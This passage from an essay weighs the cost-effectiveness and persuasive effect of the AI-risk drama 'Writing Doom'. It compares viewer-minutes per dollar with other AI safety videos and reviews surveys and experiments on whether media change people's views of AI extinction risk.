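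| Views | Share watched | Cost | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 507,000 | one third | $20,000 | 228 |
| 507,000 | one third | $40,000 | 114 |
| 507,000 | 12% | $20,000 | 82 |
| 507,000 | 12% | $40,000 | 41 |
| 1.2 million | one third | $20,000 | 540 |
| 1.2 million | one third | $40,000 | 270 |

The last two rows use the film's latest view count. They show how much an earlier count can understate a video's cost-effectiveness when people keep finding it, since the production cost stays the same.

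Abramovitch later said he had received numbers from Shepherd and added the film to his unweighted table. He didn't give the numbers in the discussion, and no quality-adjusted score for the film was found.

Even with all this uncertainty, the film produced more viewing time per dollar than advertising does. Abramovitch and Austin estimate that paid promotion on YouTube yields about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, because a view of about 15 seconds costs around three cents. Even the lowest figure in the table is five times that. On Kiely's assumptions about viewing, the film would have had to cost about $570,000 to yield as few viewer-minutes per dollar as advertising.

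Comparing the film with other AI safety videos is harder. According to the same post, good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, but Kiely's figure of 228 isn't adjusted for quality. Adjusting it could put the film below or above that range, depending on which defensible weights an evaluator chose. If an evaluator agreed fully with the film, gave its audience a weight of 2 (the lowest Abramovitch gave any channel) and gave its fidelity 0.3, the figure would fall to 137. With 4 for the audience and 0.5 for fidelity, it would rise to 456.

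Unweighted figures make a fairer comparison. In a notice for a planned fellowship for AI safety video creators, Mox gives about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar as typical of the field. The two AI in Context videos achieved roughly 545 and 154, with staff time counted in the cost. *Writing Doom* was probably at least as cost-effective as a typical AI safety video, but without knowing its real cost, nobody can say how much more cost-effective it was.

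### Whether viewing time is the right thing to count

A viewer can watch all 27 minutes of Writing Doom, enjoy the jokes and still think about AI as before. One commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bednets a charity hands out, when donors care about how many malaria cases it prevents. Another, who makes interactive training videos, pointed out that YouTube is an advertising medium and gives creators no data on whether anyone understood a video or changed their mind. Abramovitch largely agreed. He said he really wanted to buy engagement, thought, career changes, protests or letters to governments, and that viewer-minutes were an imperfect proxy for engagement.

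Abramovitch conceded less on whether all minutes of viewing count equally. Michael Dickens, another commenter, suspected that the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first, and suggested using the logarithm of viewing time. Someone else preferred 100 million people watching a two-minute introduction to 4 million watching an hour-long one. Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice, but was fairly confident he would prefer the hour-long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it. The short video would produce 200 million viewer-minutes and the long one 300 to 360 million, so he does value later minutes less, but only moderately. He defended longer videos by asking when anyone had ever taken action because of a video lasting under a minute.

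Dickens also ranked the channels by views per dollar, which ignores length. AI in Context got 36, the podcast Cognitive Revolution 23 and Robert Miles 7. On Kiely's figures *Writing Doom* would get 25, so it does well by that measure too. The dispute over length therefore matters less for the film than for a three-hour interview.

Average viewing time also doesn't show how many people finished the film, which matters most for a drama. If a third of the audience watched to the credits and everyone else left at once, the film would have the same number of viewer-minutes as if everyone had left after nine minutes. Of Kiely's 507,000 views, 169,000 would include the whole argument and the ending about prevention in the first case, and none would in the second.

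*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) argues that if the aim is action, evaluators should count successful calls to action, meaning requests that get viewers to do something specific. Trazzi's main example is a video that the YouTube channel Siliconversations released in May 2025, about how viewers could email their representatives in 17 seconds with a tool made by the campaign group ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations on a video that got 1.4 million views, but Trazzi understood from people at both organisations that it had produced far fewer emails. He thought this was because Siliconversations talked about sending emails throughout its video, rather than explaining AI risk and leaving a link.

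The comparison is good evidence that view counts don't predict action. It is weaker evidence of persuasion, because the people who sent emails may have been worried already and only needed an easy way to act. No one seems to have checked whether the emails influenced a representative.

Searches found no comparable result for *Writing Doom*, such as a count of letters, donations or sign-ups that followed from the film, and none of its characters asks the audience to do anything. Trazzi's formula multiplies views by the three quality weights, successful calls to action per view, and factors for neglectedness and originality. Taken literally, it would give any film without a call to action a score of zero. Yet in the same post he calls Shepherd a great contender for a funding recommendation, and says that someone who had seen five videos about the AI 2027 scenario would change their mind more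 after *Writing Doom* than after the average one of those videos.

He acknowledged that counting only immediate action might be short-sighted, because a video can be the first step towards a career change that takes years. When Dickens asked how many views came from people who already agreed, Abramovitch replied that, in his experience, people often need one to three years of contact with a set of ideas before they make a big career change. Trazzi proposed comparing videos only with others that serve the same purpose. This makes sense for *Writing Doom*, which should be compared with other introductions and not with a video about emailing Congress. But someone would still have to find out whether watching an introduction changes what newcomers believe.

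### Surveys and experiments on similar media

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about extinction risks, has tested whether news coverage changes people's minds about AI risk. In its first study, 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands named the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. They then read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI and answered again. The researchers counted a person's awareness as raised if AI moved up the list or appeared on it for the first time. Across the study's ten surveys of 50 people each, awareness rose in 26% to 64% of participants, with an average of 40%. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

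A follow-up in April 2023, with 350 Americans and seven new items, gave similar results, ranging from around 30% for two Fox News items to 52% for one from *The Economist*. The Existential Risk Observatory also found a small correlation between a video's length and its effect. This slightly favours a 27-minute film over a clip, but the correlation is too weak to settle the argument about early minutes.

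Neither study had a control group, and both collected answers straight after the article or video. Someone who has just watched a report about AI wiping out humanity will easily think of AI when asked to list extinction risks, and can probably guess what the researchers hope to hear. In the discussion of Abramovitch and Austin's post, the Observatory's founder gave an average "persistent conversion rate" of 22%, where conversion means changing one's stated view on whether AI is an existential risk. That is close to half of 40%, and the first study cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, so the 22% probably includes an assumption about how many people stay convinced rather than a measurement of it.

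This rate doesn't justify claiming that 1.2 million views of *Writing Doom* converted 264,000 people. Survey participants had agreed to watch a whole item, while many YouTube viewers leave early and some watch more than once. The film's audience also chose to watch it, or had it recommended by an algorithm that predicted they would like it, so more of them were probably worried about AI already. And the Observatory's items were all news or commentary, whereas *Writing Doom* is a drama.

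Video projects with more money and bigger audiences also lack good evidence that they change minds or behaviour. When 80,000 Hours launched the AI in Context channel's next big video in 2026, it reported that the first two had passed 10 million and 3 million views. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reports views for the second video and a recommendation from the YouTuber Hank Green, but does not report whether viewers changed their minds. The team has no good data on who is watching or whether they behave differently afterwards. Its guesses at the value of an hour of viewing range from a third to a three-hundredth of the value of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. For the 2026 video, the team tried to make the next steps clearer and built a new landing page, which should at least let it count clicks.

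The closest recent test of the film's argument took place at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes about why superhuman AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising common objections much as Jerry does in the film, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their estimate, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

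Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. This is encouraging for a film aimed at beginners, but these weren't typical beginners. They arrived with estimates about as high as everyone else's, and 93% of the whole group already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This study also had no control group, and one of its two researchers was the speaker.

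*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on mobilising the public about AI, mentions *The Day After*, the 1983 drama about nuclear war, and *An Inconvenient Truth* among films that made an issue more prominent and moved people to act. These successes don't show how often alarming films achieve nothing.

Experiments with written stories have had more mixed results. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports one led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about an AI risk such as deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. Concern rose after every story, but it rose more when the story followed one victim than when it gave statistics, and vividness accounted for the difference. *Writing Doom* does not follow a victim, since its characters are safe in an office and the millions who starve in Max's chess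 scenario are unnamed. But its drowned ants, caged rats and five-year-old with a company to run may be vivid enough to have a similar effect. One reader of Ward's results warned that raising concern is a poor goal unless people also come to understand something true.

Feeling that a risk is close doesn't always change what people want done about it. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), participants worked with an AI system to write a story about their own lives as if some distant scenario had happened. In the two experiments, the risk felt 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations closer to them than to people who read an expert's account. Policy attitudes shifted by 0.54 standard deviations on satellite cybersecurity but only 0.16 on science funding. Neither experiment was about AI risk, and a film can't put each viewer into the plot, so its effect on policy views could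 well be smaller.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal survey by AI Impacts, bears most directly on Shepherd's script. The argument from expert opinion did worst, and arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised people's estimates of doom more than arguments about dangerous new agents, the film's subject. Adding counterarguments reversed the effect. A reader quoted on the AI Impacts blog suggested following each counterargument with a reply, in the hope of cancelling the damage done by mentioning an objection. Shepherd's characters do this for most of the film. If the reader is right, their replies are essential to the film's persuasive power, and the objection about how goals form, which they leave largely unanswered, could make it less persuasive to some viewers.

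No study of *Writing Doom* itself turned up, and Shepherd relies on anecdotal reports from people who have shown it to others. Changes in public opinion don't reveal the film's effect either. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of Americans who named AI among their top three extinction risks rose from about 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023. The Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* later reported 24%, and its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reported 34%. The latter tentatively attributes the latest rise to faster AI progress and a summer of incidents with rogue AI. That ten-point rise represents more than 25 million American adults, over twenty times the number of views the film has had worldwide.
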